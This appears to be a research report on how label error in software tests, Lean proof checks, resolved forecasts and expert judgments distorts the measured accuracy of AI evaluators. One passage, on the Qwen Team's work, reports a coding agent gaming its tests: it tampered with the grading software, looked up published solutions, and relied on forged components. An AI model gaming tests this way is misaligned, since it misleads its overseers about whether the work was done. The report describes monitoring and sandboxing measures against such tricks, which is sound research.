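Both percentages are shares of all 731 tasks, but neither review looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher. The reviews differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers identified this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the pipeline did so in 4.1%. A method that starts from failed attempts will tend to miss these tests, because they cause no failures. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

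The audits brought human experts back into a process meant to work without them. Having six engineers review each of 138 problems took at least 828 reviews, and having five review each of 286 took 1,430. OpenAI also notes that flaws have become easier to find because models can now inspect tests and failed attempts in far more depth.

### How label error imitates a lag

As generators improve, a larger share of the "incorrect" labels from the same tests can be false. Suppose a set of tests wrongly rejects 3% of correct programs and never passes an incorrect one. If a generator writes 10,000 programs and half are correct, the tests reject all 5,000 incorrect programs and 150 of the correct ones, so about 3% of the 5,150 "incorrect" labels are false. If a later generator also writes 10,000 programs and 98% are correct, the tests reject all 200 incorrect programs and 294 of the 9,800 correct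 ones, so about 60% of the 494 "incorrect" labels are false.

An evaluator with a true positive rate of 0.95 and a true negative rate of 0.80 judges both sets. It rejects 160 of the second generator's 200 incorrect programs. It also rightly accepts about 279 of the 294 correct programs mislabeled as incorrect, but the scoring counts each of these as a missed error. In total it rejects about 175 of the 494 programs labeled incorrect, so its measured true negative rate is 0.35. The same calculation gives 0.78 for the first generator.

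| Share of programs that are correct | "Incorrect" labels per 10,000 programs | Share of those labels that are false | Measured true negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,150 | 2.9% | 0.78 |
| 80% | 2,240 | 10.7% | 0.72 |
| 90% | 1,270 | 21.3% | 0.64 |
| 98% | 494 | 59.5% | 0.35 |

In general, if *p* is the share of programs that are correct, *a* the share of correct programs that the tests reject, and *b* the share of incorrect programs that they pass, the false share of the "incorrect" labels is

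f = pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)),

and the measured rate is

measured true negative rate = (1 − f) × true negative rate + f × (1 − true positive rate).

The evaluator's true positive rate stays at 0.95 throughout, but its measured balanced accuracy drops from 86% to 65%. Zhou and colleagues also saw the true negative rate fall, but not the true positive rate, as generators got stronger. Label error can produce this pattern even if the evaluator and the difficulty of the errors stay the same, so the pattern alone can't show that newer errors are harder to catch.

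The example assumes that the evaluator treats correct programs that the tests wrongly reject like any other correct programs. If the evaluator shares the tests' biases, for instance against unusual solutions, it will reject more of these programs and the measured drop will be smaller.

Passing incorrect programs has the largest effect when the generator is weak. Suppose that the tests pass 10% of incorrect programs and reject no correct ones. If a generator is right only 20% of the time, 29% of its "correct" labels are false, and the same evaluator's measured true positive rate is 0.74. If the generator is right 98% of the time, there is almost no effect. With this kind of error, an unchanged evaluator would seem to improve as generators do. But the share of incorrect programs that pass may also rise as generators get stronger, as it did with the fixed tests in Iyengar's study.

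Researchers who knew the false share could solve the second equation for the real true negative rate, but for strong generators they would need to know that share very precisely. If experts audited 100 of the rejected programs in the last row, ordinary sampling error could lead them to find that 55% or 65% of the labels are false instead of 60%. The corrected rate would then be 0.72 or 0.92 instead of 0.80. Repairing the labels is therefore safer than correcting the rate afterwards.

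### How much label error there is in practice

Zhang and colleagues also found that false labels were concentrated among failures in SWE-Gym, a collection of GitHub problems used to train coding agents. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each condition in the tests and flagged any that might reject a correct patch. Agents built on the two models then wrote alternative patches that followed the problem report but differed from the reference patch in the flagged detail. A flag counted only if the tests rejected such a patch. By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks had tests that reject correct patches.

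The researchers also had a small model attempt each task eight times. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those it never solved had tests that reject correct patches, a fault that a clearer description could not or did not fix, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Whether an alternative patch is a reasonable reading of the report is still a model's opinion, but two of the researchers, who did not see the model's verdicts, both agreed with 33 of 45 flags. Repairs also supported the flags. Once the missing requirement was stated, the small model passed an average of 2.1 more of its eight attempts, and on one task a single added sentence raised its passes from zero to seven.

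Such flaws affect whole tasks rather than individual answers, so their effect depends on whether evaluators judge answers in pairs or singly. If a task's tests reject every reasonable patch, no answer is labeled correct, so the task yields no pair of correct and incorrect answers. It still adds false labels to a set of answers judged singly. If the tests reject only some reasonable patches, a pair may consist of two correct patches, and the evaluator can only guess which one is labeled correct.

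Real software tests sometimes pass incorrect programs. Zhang and colleagues examined 1,854 different patches that had passed the tests on the audited tasks. They showed that 26.1% were wrong by running a counterexample, and could not determine whether another 37.3% were correct.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) corrected the labels in SWE-Bench Pro for strong generators, repairing or dropping 480 of its 731 tasks (66%). Almost half of these changes concerned only the grading software, so 66% is not the share of wrong labels. One task asked for a list of installed Mac applications, and the tests expected the name "Sample" although a reasonable reading of the instructions gave "Sample.app". Every system failed this task until the instructions mentioned the missing step, and then all five systems in the comparison solved it. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the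 new version.

This leaves Opus 5 with four failures. If two of them were mislabeled, half of its "incorrect" answers would be correct. A series of evaluator tests would need many more failures. Collecting 200 at this rate would take about 50 runs through the whole benchmark, or some 32,000 attempts, and the failures would probably be on the same few problems. The series therefore needs harder problems, even if the labels on the old ones are good.

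Label error doesn't explain every decline. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three fixed evaluators judge patches by 35 coding agents for 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The agents passed the tests on 20.0% to 77.6% of the problems. When agents were compared on the same problems, the evaluators accepted failed patches from stronger agents more often. The correlation between an agent's pass rate and the evaluators' tendency to accept its failed patches averaged 0.82. One evaluator, GPT-6 Sol, accepted 2% of one agent's failed patches and 69% of another's.

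Li checked whether false labels could be responsible. GPT-5.5 received the report, the reference patch, the tests and the agent's patch, but not the test result or the evaluators' verdicts. By its assessment, the tests were wrong about 41 (23.4%) of the 175 failed patches that at least two evaluators had accepted. This share was no higher for strong agents than for weak ones. Adjusting for the disputed labels lowered the evaluators' average false acceptance rate by only two to four percentage points and hardly changed its link with the agents' strength.

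These results support the view that strong generators' errors really are harder to catch, but they are less reassuring about the future. GPT-5.5 may miss the same errors as the evaluators, and no engineer has reviewed the patches. The best agent also passed less than 80% of the problems. At that pass rate, the example's 3% error rate would make only about a tenth of the "incorrect" labels false, but this share rises steeply at pass rates above 90%, where the leading systems are now.

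### Remedies and their costs

Extra model-written tests catch more incorrect programs. Yu and colleagues had a model write tests for parts of the code that the original tests never ran. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed, and further tests to reject them. On SWE-bench Verified, the new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 patches that had passed before, and the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The earlier *UTBoost* project (2025) rejected 92 (15.7%) of 584 passing patches on 26 problems with weak tests.

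The computing cost $4.98 for each problem whose tests improved. But the new tests can be too strict. When Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 problems by hand, they found 53 with new tests tied to details of the reference patch, and had to correct those tests. They examined only 100 of the 2,184 rejected patches individually, so some of the others may still be correct. With a strong generator, stricter tests can do more harm than good unless someone checks the result. If they wrongly reject one more correct program in a hundred, a generator that is right 98% of the time gets 98 additional false labels per 10,000 programs, of which only 200 are actually wrong.

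**Several reference solutions** guard against overly strict tests. A test checked against only one correct program may reject all the others, and a second correct program, written independently, can reveal this. Zhang and colleagues kept a new test only if the reference patch and every patch not shown to be wrong passed it. This cautious rule limited what the tests could find, and they caught about a quarter of the known wrong patches. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) applies the idea in a benchmark for test writers, with a pool of correct patches and a pool of incorrect ones for every problem.

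Dan and colleagues had one engineer repair a task's instructions and a second engineer solve the task from the new instructions alone, without having seen the original or the reference patch. They kept the repair only if the second engineer's solution passed. In total, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task.

Failures need re-auditing at each refresh because some flaws stay hidden until generators are good enough to run into them. In the same project, a review of strong agents' failed attempts found 39 flawed tasks that a comparison of instructions with tests had missed. At each refresh, engineers could review every problem that the newest generator fails, and there will be fewer of these on a given set as generators improve.

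Auditing only failures would correct only one kind of error, so auditors also need a sample of passing programs. They should also review some labels that evaluators agree with, because if they reviewed only disputed labels, every correction would favour the evaluators. Li's design includes cases in which tests and evaluators agreed. GPT-5.5 disputed the label in 2.9% of those cases, compared with 49.1% of the passing patches that most evaluators had rejected.

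**Private problems** reduce contamination. OpenAI now recommends benchmarks made of problems that experts write for the purpose and keep private. For *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), engineers from the Toptal network designed, built and verified every task. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes tasks in private code licensed from companies. The leading system solved only 38.8%, so such problems can still supply plenty of failures. But Real-SWE has just ten tasks, so even with 640 scored runs, a single flawed test would mislabel the answers to a tenth of the benchmark.

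Keeping problems private also prevents outsiders from checking the labels. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes that every leaderboard be published with a record of its audits. The record would include the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaned subset. The operator of a private set could publish most of this record, and release the problems once they are no longer in use.

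### Whether tests must change as agents improve

*The Verification Horizon* argues that this maintenance never ends. The Qwen Team distrusts any fixed check partly because users often can't state everything they want until they see a program that gets it wrong. The team wants a check that takes few enough resources to use in training, is faithful to what the user meant, and holds up against a generator that learns to exploit it. In the team's view, tests take few resources and are fairly robust but cover only a small part of what the user meant, so developers have to keep rebuilding them, and the monitoring around them, as agents improve.

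The evidence comes from training a coding agent whose attempts passed the tests 60% of the time. The team had already closed some loopholes, and attempts in which the agent tampered with the grading software passed only 41% of the time. The agent could still look up the published solution, which it did in 4.3% of attempts, and 72% of those passed. Without monitoring, the pass rate stayed high late in training while the share of problems solved without such shortcuts fell sharply. The team now reviews recent attempts after each stretch of training and adds any new trick to the list its monitor checks for.

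This is good evidence that a grading system needs upkeep, but weaker evidence that tests become less reliable as generators improve. A fixed test gives the same verdict on the same program no matter how strong the generator is, and if a model can look up the answer, the fault is in the test conditions. Dan and colleagues dealt with similar tricks without rewriting the tests. They blocked network access and graded each patch in a fresh copy of the system, where patches that relied on forged software components failed. They also dropped tasks whose tests were at fault, and they refused to change a test to fit an instruction because this would change what the benchmark measures.

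*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) looks for weaknesses in the tests. The agent can see tests that check each feature separately, while hidden tests combine the same features as a real user would. An agent that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones hasn't done the job. If the gap between visible and hidden test results widens from one generation of agents to the next, the same visible tests are becoming a worse source of labels.

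If a series that tracks evaluators adopts new tests, the labels and the answers change at the same time, which makes changes in scores harder to interpret. This problem is easier to correct with tests than with experts, because operators who have kept every program and every verdict can run the new tests on the old programs and recompute all the past scores for little more than the cost of computing. The difference between an evaluator's scores on the same programs under the old and new tests shows how much of a change in its score came from the labels.

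Tests can supply correct labels only where someone can write adequate ones. For whole software projects built from a written description, *The Verification Horizon* reports that a full set could require hundreds of tests, and that each implementation has special cases that no fixed set anticipates. The Qwen Team instead uses an AI agent to inspect such projects. When the agent chose among up to four versions of a project, it picked the one that scored best on the original tests 67.4% of the time, using the most successful of five prompts. A series could include an agent like this among the evaluators it tests, but if the agent also supplied the labels, the other evaluators would get credit for agreeing with it even where it is wrong.

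## Machine-checked proofs and resolved forecasts as the source of correct labels

Proof checkers and real-world events can also supply labels without an expert reading every answer. A proof checker such as Lean confirms correct proofs very reliably, but a proof it rejects may still be sound. A safer way to collect incorrect proofs is to have models try to prove false statements. Forecasts can be labelled once the outcome is known, and no model can have memorised the outcome if the forecast was made before the event. But many individual outcomes depend on luck, so it can take hundreds of questions to tell a good evaluator from a mediocre one.

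### What Lean certifies

Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The user writes a formal statement and a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions and axioms. The kernel rejects a proof with even one gap, however long or difficult the proof is.

When a proof checker accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not match what its author intended. For example, someone might want to state in Lean that n − 1 is less than n for every natural number n. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0 and the statement is false for n = 0. Other mistakes make a statement too easy to prove. One problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, assumed that no number smaller than N was a period, but the formal definition counted 0 as a period, so the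 assumption could never hold. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a trivial proof was enough.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes this case in an audit of five Lean benchmarks. Automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings across 13 versions of the benchmarks, which contain about 10,000 problems in total. In 398 cases the checks also produced formal evidence of a defect, such as a counterexample or contradictory assumptions. Neither number is an error rate, because the versions share problems and some warnings are false alarms.

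The software around the kernel can fail too. In versions of Lean before 4.20, a bug let one command report success even though the kernel had never checked the proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that at least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a theorem-proving model, depended on this bug. A newer tool called Comparator prevents some of these failures by rejecting unusual axioms and checking that the model proved the original statement.

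Whether a formal statement is faithful is a matter of judgment, and people sometimes get it wrong. *SemantEq* (2026) re-examined a benchmark in which people had judged whether pairs of formal statements were equivalent. It reviewed only the pairs that people had called equivalent, and changed 102 labels in a test set of 1,452 pairs, or 7%. At least eight of the changes reflect a stricter criterion rather than a mistake. Models miss such errors too. During *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize statistical learning theory, three wrong statements survived several rounds of AI review. The agent kept failing to complete the proofs and proposed ever larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it, which takes some expert time but far less than reading the proofs.

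### Labels for research-level proofs

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, open since 2008, with a system running a non-public Anthropic model. The conjecture concerns low-degree polynomials that map a string of bits to a value between 0 and 1. It states that if the value varies noticeably from string to string, at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it. This implies that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at answering yes-or-no questions about most random inputs.

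PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) comes with a complete formalization in Lean. Someone still has to confirm that the definitions and the final statement match the conjecture, but Lean's kernel checks the rest. This check is valuable because a proof can read clearly and still be wrong. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a 19-page proof of the same conjecture. Before studying it carefully, Aaronson wrote in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* (2019) that it looked "very approachable and clear". Aaronson recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that the proof turned out to be wrong.

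Other recent proofs are too long for anyone to label by reading. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge obtained from Anthropic models has 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second would take about 200 days without a break. Lean can also provide labels before experts do. OpenAI released 372 mathematical results in October 2026, some with Lean certificates, and a day later *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) noted that people had understood almost none of the proofs.

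Lean already checks formal proofs, so evaluators are mainly useful for proofs in ordinary language. An ordinary-language proof may have a gap that its formal counterpart fills, so a certificate for the formal proof doesn't guarantee that the ordinary-language version is correct. Researchers building a series would have to confirm that the two versions make the same argument.

Lean also covers only what someone can formalize. Researchers at ETH Zurich run MathArena, a platform whose ArXivLean benchmark consists of theorems from recent papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) explains that a reviewer keeps only theorems whose proofs are reasonable to formalize, because models otherwise score near zero. The best score it reports on the 53 theorems of the September edition is 47.2%, by Claude Opus 5.5. Organising the work better helps considerably. *Maestro* (Li,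 Shui and colleagues, 2026) had one AI agent coordinate many others, all running Claude Opus 5, and proved 34 of the 48 theorems in the June edition, while the same model in its usual coding tool proved 19. Coverage is growing, but for now a series based on Lean would favour the kinds of mathematics that are easiest to formalize.

### Why a failed formal proof is a poor "incorrect" label

Lean may reject a formal proof because the mathematics is wrong, or because of a misused command or a clumsy translation. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) measured how often this matters. They had Claude models write proofs in numbered steps, each with a sentence of ordinary mathematics and a matching line of Lean. The models got no feedback from Lean, so the errors were their own. If a proof failed, the first failing step and all later steps were labeled "incorrect".

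Claude Opus 5 then read 99 of the proofs without seeing the labels. It disputed only one of the 52 that Lean had accepted. Of the 47 labeled incorrect, it found no error in 20, or 43%. Some of those 20 may contain errors that Opus 5 missed, but a second audit suggested that the labels were wrong. When the recorded cause of failure was a formalization problem, such as rewriting an equation in the wrong direction, Opus 5 judged the flagged step sound in 77% to 93% of cases.

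Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore removed these proofs and kept only failures that a model had classified as mathematical. This didn't fully solve the problem. In each of the two largest remaining classes, Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 flagged steps sound, and the researchers think most of these were correct but had failed for formal reasons. They also built a test set of 100 correct and 100 incorrect proofs. Four leading models labeled every step correctly in 72% to 80% of the proofs, and all four got the same 26 proofs wrong, which may be hard or mislabeled.

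A Lean-based checker for students had similar trouble. *LeanSide* (2026) reports that experts judged 56 proofs from its user studies fully correct. The system marked 11 of these as containing an error and four as incomplete, so it did not accept 27% of the correct proofs.

Lean's "correct" labels are therefore much more reliable than its "incorrect" ones. Lean also can't show that a proof like the one from 2019 is wrong by refuting its conclusion, because the conclusion is true, so someone has to find the faulty step.

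### Proofs of false statements

If Lean has verified that a statement is false, every attempted proof of it contains an error, so each one can be labeled incorrect without anyone reading it. The remaining task is to collect plausible false statements and get models to "prove" them.

*Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li et al., 2026) makes candidate claims by dropping an assumption from a proved theorem. For example, the theorem that every prime number greater than 2 is odd becomes the claim that every prime number is odd, and 2 is a counterexample. In general, dropping H₁ from a theorem that H₁ and H₂ together imply C leaves the claim that H₂ implies C. To refute that claim, a model must find an x for which H₂ is true and C is false, and prove both facts in Lean.

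The refutation is essential because an altered theorem may still be true. For example, "Every multiple of 4 greater than 10 is even" remains true without "greater than 10". Li and colleagues made 575,000 altered statements and set 3,000 aside for validation. The models they trained refuted about 49% of those 3,000 on the first attempt and 54% within nine attempts. The rest may be true or just hard to refute, so a series should exclude them.

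Altering the formal statement is also safer than altering the English one. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) tested how models translate a problem into Lean when someone has changed a number in it. Among the translations that clearly either kept or undid the change, Gemini 3.1 Pro undid it in 77% on one set of problems and 86% on another. A series that relied on such translations could label the altered theorem using a Lean proof about the original.

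Two benchmarks already use false statements, though neither verifies in Lean that they are false. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) started with more than 600 problems from 2025 competitions. GPT-5-mini used each problem's known solution to write a plausible false version, such as one asking for a proof that a polynomial has no nonreal root when it must have one. An International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reviewed the results and kept 501. A second reviewer checked 100 of them and found one that might be true and two that were too obviously false.

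GPT-5, the best of 11 models, gave a false proof or derivation for 28.5% of the problems, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 70.1%. On the proof problems, GPT-5 accepted the false statement more often when the original problem was too hard for it to solve (47.2%) than when it could solve it (20.8%).

One experiment tested evaluation directly by having Qwen3-4B write four responses to each problem and then choose among them in a knockout tournament. This lowered its rate of false proofs by 5.3 percentage points, from 55.5%. Choosing an honest response whenever there was one would have lowered the rate by a little over 12 points, so the model achieved roughly two-fifths of the possible reduction. Petrov and colleagues conclude that model judges often prefer the false proof.

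The other benchmark, BrokenArXiv, is part of MathArena and gets new questions every month. By October 2026 it had 415 questions, 163 of them in active use. At first its makers wrote questions by altering true statements from paper abstracts. Since August they have used only claims that a recent paper refutes, such as a disproved conjecture. One question asks for a proof that some nonabelian group of odd order has a commuting probability of exactly 1/17, meaning that two random elements commute one time in 17. A model checks each refutation against the paper, then a person reviews the question.

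Another model scores the responses. A response earns 0 points for claiming to prove the false statement, 1 for changing the statement without saying so, 2 for admitting failure or admitting that it changed the statement, and 3 for recognising that the statement is false. Scoring responses this way is much easier than checking a proof, and the model agreed with a human grader on 95 of 100 responses. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol earned 80.2% of the available points and Gemini 4 Argon earned 39.8%. A model that always gave up would earn 66.7%. Gemini averaged about 1.2 points per response, so at least 40% of its responses earned 0 or 1.

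The strongest generators are producing fewer false proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues collected 168 responses from GPT-6 Astra to the August questions, and none claimed to prove a false statement. In 77 the model called the statement false, and in the other 91 it wrote that it could not prove it. A series that needs the best generator's errors would have found none here and would have to use harder statements or weaker generators. Telling a strong model to write false proofs would produce more errors, but they may not resemble the ones it makes without that instruction.

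A false statement also has no correct proof to pair with an incorrect one. One solution is to ask generators to prove or disprove the statement. A disproof verified in Lean is then the correct answer, and a claimed proof is the incorrect one. But an evaluator could pick the right answer by finding a counterexample, without noticing what is wrong with the proof. The series should therefore also include some wrong proofs of true statements, labeled by experts who have located the error.

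### How events score forecasts

A forecasting question needs a clear criterion and a deadline, for example whether a named bill will become law by 30 June. After the deadline, anyone can look up the answer. But the outcome doesn't make a 70% forecast correct or incorrect, since an event with a 70% chance should not happen three times in ten. Reducing forecasts to yes or no would lose most of the information. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that forecasts of 55% and 95% make the same yes-or-no prediction with very different confidence.

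The Brier score keeps that information. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true probability is *q* and the forecast is *p*, then

expected Brier score = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is zero only when the forecast equals the true probability, and the second is unavoidable uncertainty. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper score, because someone who believed the chance was 70% would do best by saying 100%.

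Before the event, an evaluator could read two forecasts with their reasoning and choose the one it expects to score better. For example, the true probability might be 70% and the forecasts 70% and 50%.

| Outcome | Chance | Score of the 70% forecast | Score of the 50% forecast | Advantage of the 70% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 70% | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Event doesn't happen | 30% | 0.49 | 0.25 | −0.24 |
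| Expected value | | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

The better forecast has an expected advantage of 0.04 but loses on 30% of such questions, so even a perfect evaluator would seem wrong 30% of the time. The advantage has a standard deviation of 0.4 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.183, so its average over *n* questions has a standard error of 0.183/√*n*. The expected advantage is twice the standard error when *n* is about 84.

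More generally, if one forecast equals the true probability and the other is off by *d*, the number of questions is

n = 16 × q(1 − q) / d².

Comparing a 70% forecast with a 60% forecast, instead of a 50% one, takes 336 questions. Strong generators will probably give similar forecasts, so the number of questions needed will grow as generators improve. These figures also hold only if the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same election provide much less evidence than ten about unrelated events.

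Comparing two evaluators takes even more questions. If one picks the better forecast 90% of the time and the other 80%, their average scores differ by only 0.004. It takes at least 880 questions like the one in the table for that difference to be twice its standard error, even if both evaluators judge the same questions.

Scoring an evaluator by how often it picks the winner would reward it for choosing overconfident forecasts, which is a worse problem than noise. Suppose the forecasts are 70% and 99%, and the true probability is still 70%. The 99% forecast has a worse expected Brier score, 0.294 compared with 0.21, but it wins whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. An evaluator would therefore pick the most winners by choosing the 99% forecast. A series should instead give the evaluator the Brier score of the forecast it picks.

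It should also compare the evaluator with simple averaging. The average of 70% and 50% is 60%, which has an expected score of 0.22. An evaluator must pick the better of the two forecasts 75% of the time to match that score.

### Professionals, bots and the missing test of evaluators

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a regular tournament, FutureEval, that compares AI bots with each other and with professional forecasters. In the spring 2026 round, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions about events between January and May. The main comparison is between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots. It uses another proper scoring rule, based on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome, and a score of zero means the two teams were equally accurate.

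In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found the professionals ahead by 20.03 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval of 11.4 to 28.6. A lead of 20 points means giving the actual outcome about 22% more probability on average. The professionals had led by between 8.9 and 17.7 points in the previous three quarters, and Metaculus saw no clear trend across the four. When it announced the summer 2026 tournament, Metaculus pointed to a leaderboard that compares professionals with leading models more continuously than the seasonal tournaments do.

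More recent results from ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, are closer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes that the best models are now probably about as accurate as superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Parity would weaken the case for using expert forecasters to label the best models' forecasts, but the outcomes of events can still provide the labels.

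Both projects test generators. No published study appears to have tested whether models can tell, before an event's outcome is known, which of two reasoned forecasts will score better. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025) describes the closest work, a pilot in which models bet play money on whether other models would answer questions correctly. FutureEval already collects forecasts from many bots before each event. If the bots' makers also supplied the reasoning, evaluators could judge pairs of forecasts while the questions were still open.

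Such a test would need to account for market prices. The analysis *The copier line* found that 442 of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and none demonstrably beat it. An evaluator could therefore do well by choosing whichever forecast was closer to the price, without assessing the reasoning. The series could report how well this rule does, or use questions that have no market. The same analysis found that the superforecasters' published index fell 4.7 points in four months because the scale's reference point had moved, although their underlying score had not changed, so the series should publish the raw scores too.

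### How the two sources compare

| | Machine-checked proofs | Resolved forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Short once a formal proof exists | Weeks or months, until the event |
| Coverage | Mathematics that someone can formalize | Events with a clear criterion and deadline |
| Noise | Unfaithful statements; sound proofs that Lean rejects | Mostly luck, plus some disputed outcomes |
| Leakage | Published proofs can enter training data | None if evaluators judge before the event |

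Proofs are better for comparing evaluators precisely, because luck doesn't affect the label if the formal statement matches the intended claim. A few hundred proofs can show a ten-point difference in accuracy that might take a thousand forecasts to detect. Forecasts cover politics, business and other subjects in which evaluators must weigh incomplete evidence. Neither source covers work with no formal criterion and no outcome to wait for, such as a research proposal.

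Outcomes can also be unclear. On the betting site Polymarket, holders of a digital token vote on disputed results. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) found that models with access to public information closely matched the final decisions but could not predict from a question's wording whether it would be disputed. Evaluators running a series therefore can't screen out all such questions in advance, and should drop the disputed ones or report them separately.

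The strongest argument for forecasts is that they make leakage easier to prevent. MathArena limits leakage in mathematics by drawing on recent papers, blocking internet access and retiring its monthly questions after three months. For forecasts, saving and dating the evaluator's verdict is enough, because no one knew the outcome at the time.

The protection ends when the event happens. A model released in 2027 may know how the events of 2026 turned out, so it can't fairly judge forecasts from that year. Old forecasts therefore can't serve as a fixed set for measuring how much evaluators have improved. Instead, old and new generators can forecast each new set of questions, all using the same supplied news articles. Old and new evaluators can then judge all the forecasts before the events happen, for as long as the older models remain available.

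## TASTE and the tasks that have no automatic check

No software test, proof checker or later event can show which of two research proposals is better, so the labels have to come from people's opinions. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests evaluators on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals labelled by experienced researchers. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

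### How researchers labelled the proposals

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. It read 93 projects that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship programme, worked out what questions might have prompted them, and wrote new proposals to answer those questions. After several rounds of filtering, 45 questions remained, with three proposals each.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (typical of a full-time researcher). Four of them rated each question's proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

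Before the discussions, researchers who compared the same two proposals agreed 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues counted only revised judgments made with "strong" confidence. That figure compares researchers who had not talked to each other, so partners persuading one another cannot be the only reason for the rise. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. Other disagreements would remain even after careful reading, because researchers had different expectations of how well a technique would work (23%) or gave different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility (21%).

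A pair of proposals entered the benchmark if one researcher had strong confidence in their scores for both and the scores differed by at least two points. That researcher's preference became the label, and a single researcher supplied about 40% of the labels. For many pairs, nobody else had scored both proposals, so the 77% agreement estimate often compares one person's score for the first proposal with another person's score for the second. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

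Even a perfect evaluator would probably not score 100% on such labels. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each researcher finds it independently with probability *a*. Two researchers then agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)², which equals 77% when *a* is about 0.87. At that accuracy, about 13% of the labels are wrong, so a perfect evaluator would score about 87%.

### What the scores show

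The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%, where guessing earns 50%. This spread is about what chance would produce. If all 19 had guessed, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 5.2 points, compared with the actual 5.1, and the best score would have been close to 60%. Shared mistakes would narrow the spread, so there may be some real differences between the models, but the ranking is very weak evidence of them. Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest model tested, scored 56%, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 51%.

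Fable 5 may be an exception. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason longer, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. This implies that it got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, where both proposals answered the same question. On those pairs, models tended to prefer the proposal that answered the question more directly, although the instructions told researchers to ignore this. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 points. Part of the low score therefore comes from judging proposals by their directness, which a different prompt might correct.

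Newer models did no better than older ones. The seven released in July 2026 averaged 52%, the same as the 12 earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol and six other models scored below 50%, but a model that guesses would do so about half the time. So only a score under about 40% would suggest judgment worse than guessing.

One objection to all these results is that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time and information. The researchers spent 90 minutes reading 15 proposals and another hour discussing them, which is ten minutes per proposal in total. The models judged from the text and the scoring instructions, without discussing the proposals or looking up earlier work. Looking up earlier work might have helped both groups, since 9% of the researchers' disagreements arose because one of them didn't know of relevant research. TASTE may therefore measure first impressions more than considered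 judgment.

The comparison between people and models also favours the people, because they had discussed the proposals. Before discussion, even strongly confident judgments with a two-point difference matched other researchers' preferences only 59% of the time when the proposals were for different questions. The results show that models do worse than researchers who have discussed a proposal, but they don't show that models do worse than a researcher working alone.

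### How large a test must be

With 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 92), or 5.1 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 70%. If two models each judged a different set of 92 pairs, the 95% interval for the difference between their scores would be about ±14 points, so a fall of ten points from one model to the next could easily be noise.

Comparing models on the same pairs helps, because the pairs that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose one model gets nine more pairs right than another, a difference of about ten points. If they differ on 37 pairs, 23 in favour of the first model and 14 in favour of the second, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance almost 20% of the time. If they differ on only 15 pairs, 12 to 3, it would occur less than 4% of the time. The benefit depends on how much the models' mistakes overlap, and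 there is none if the models guess independently.

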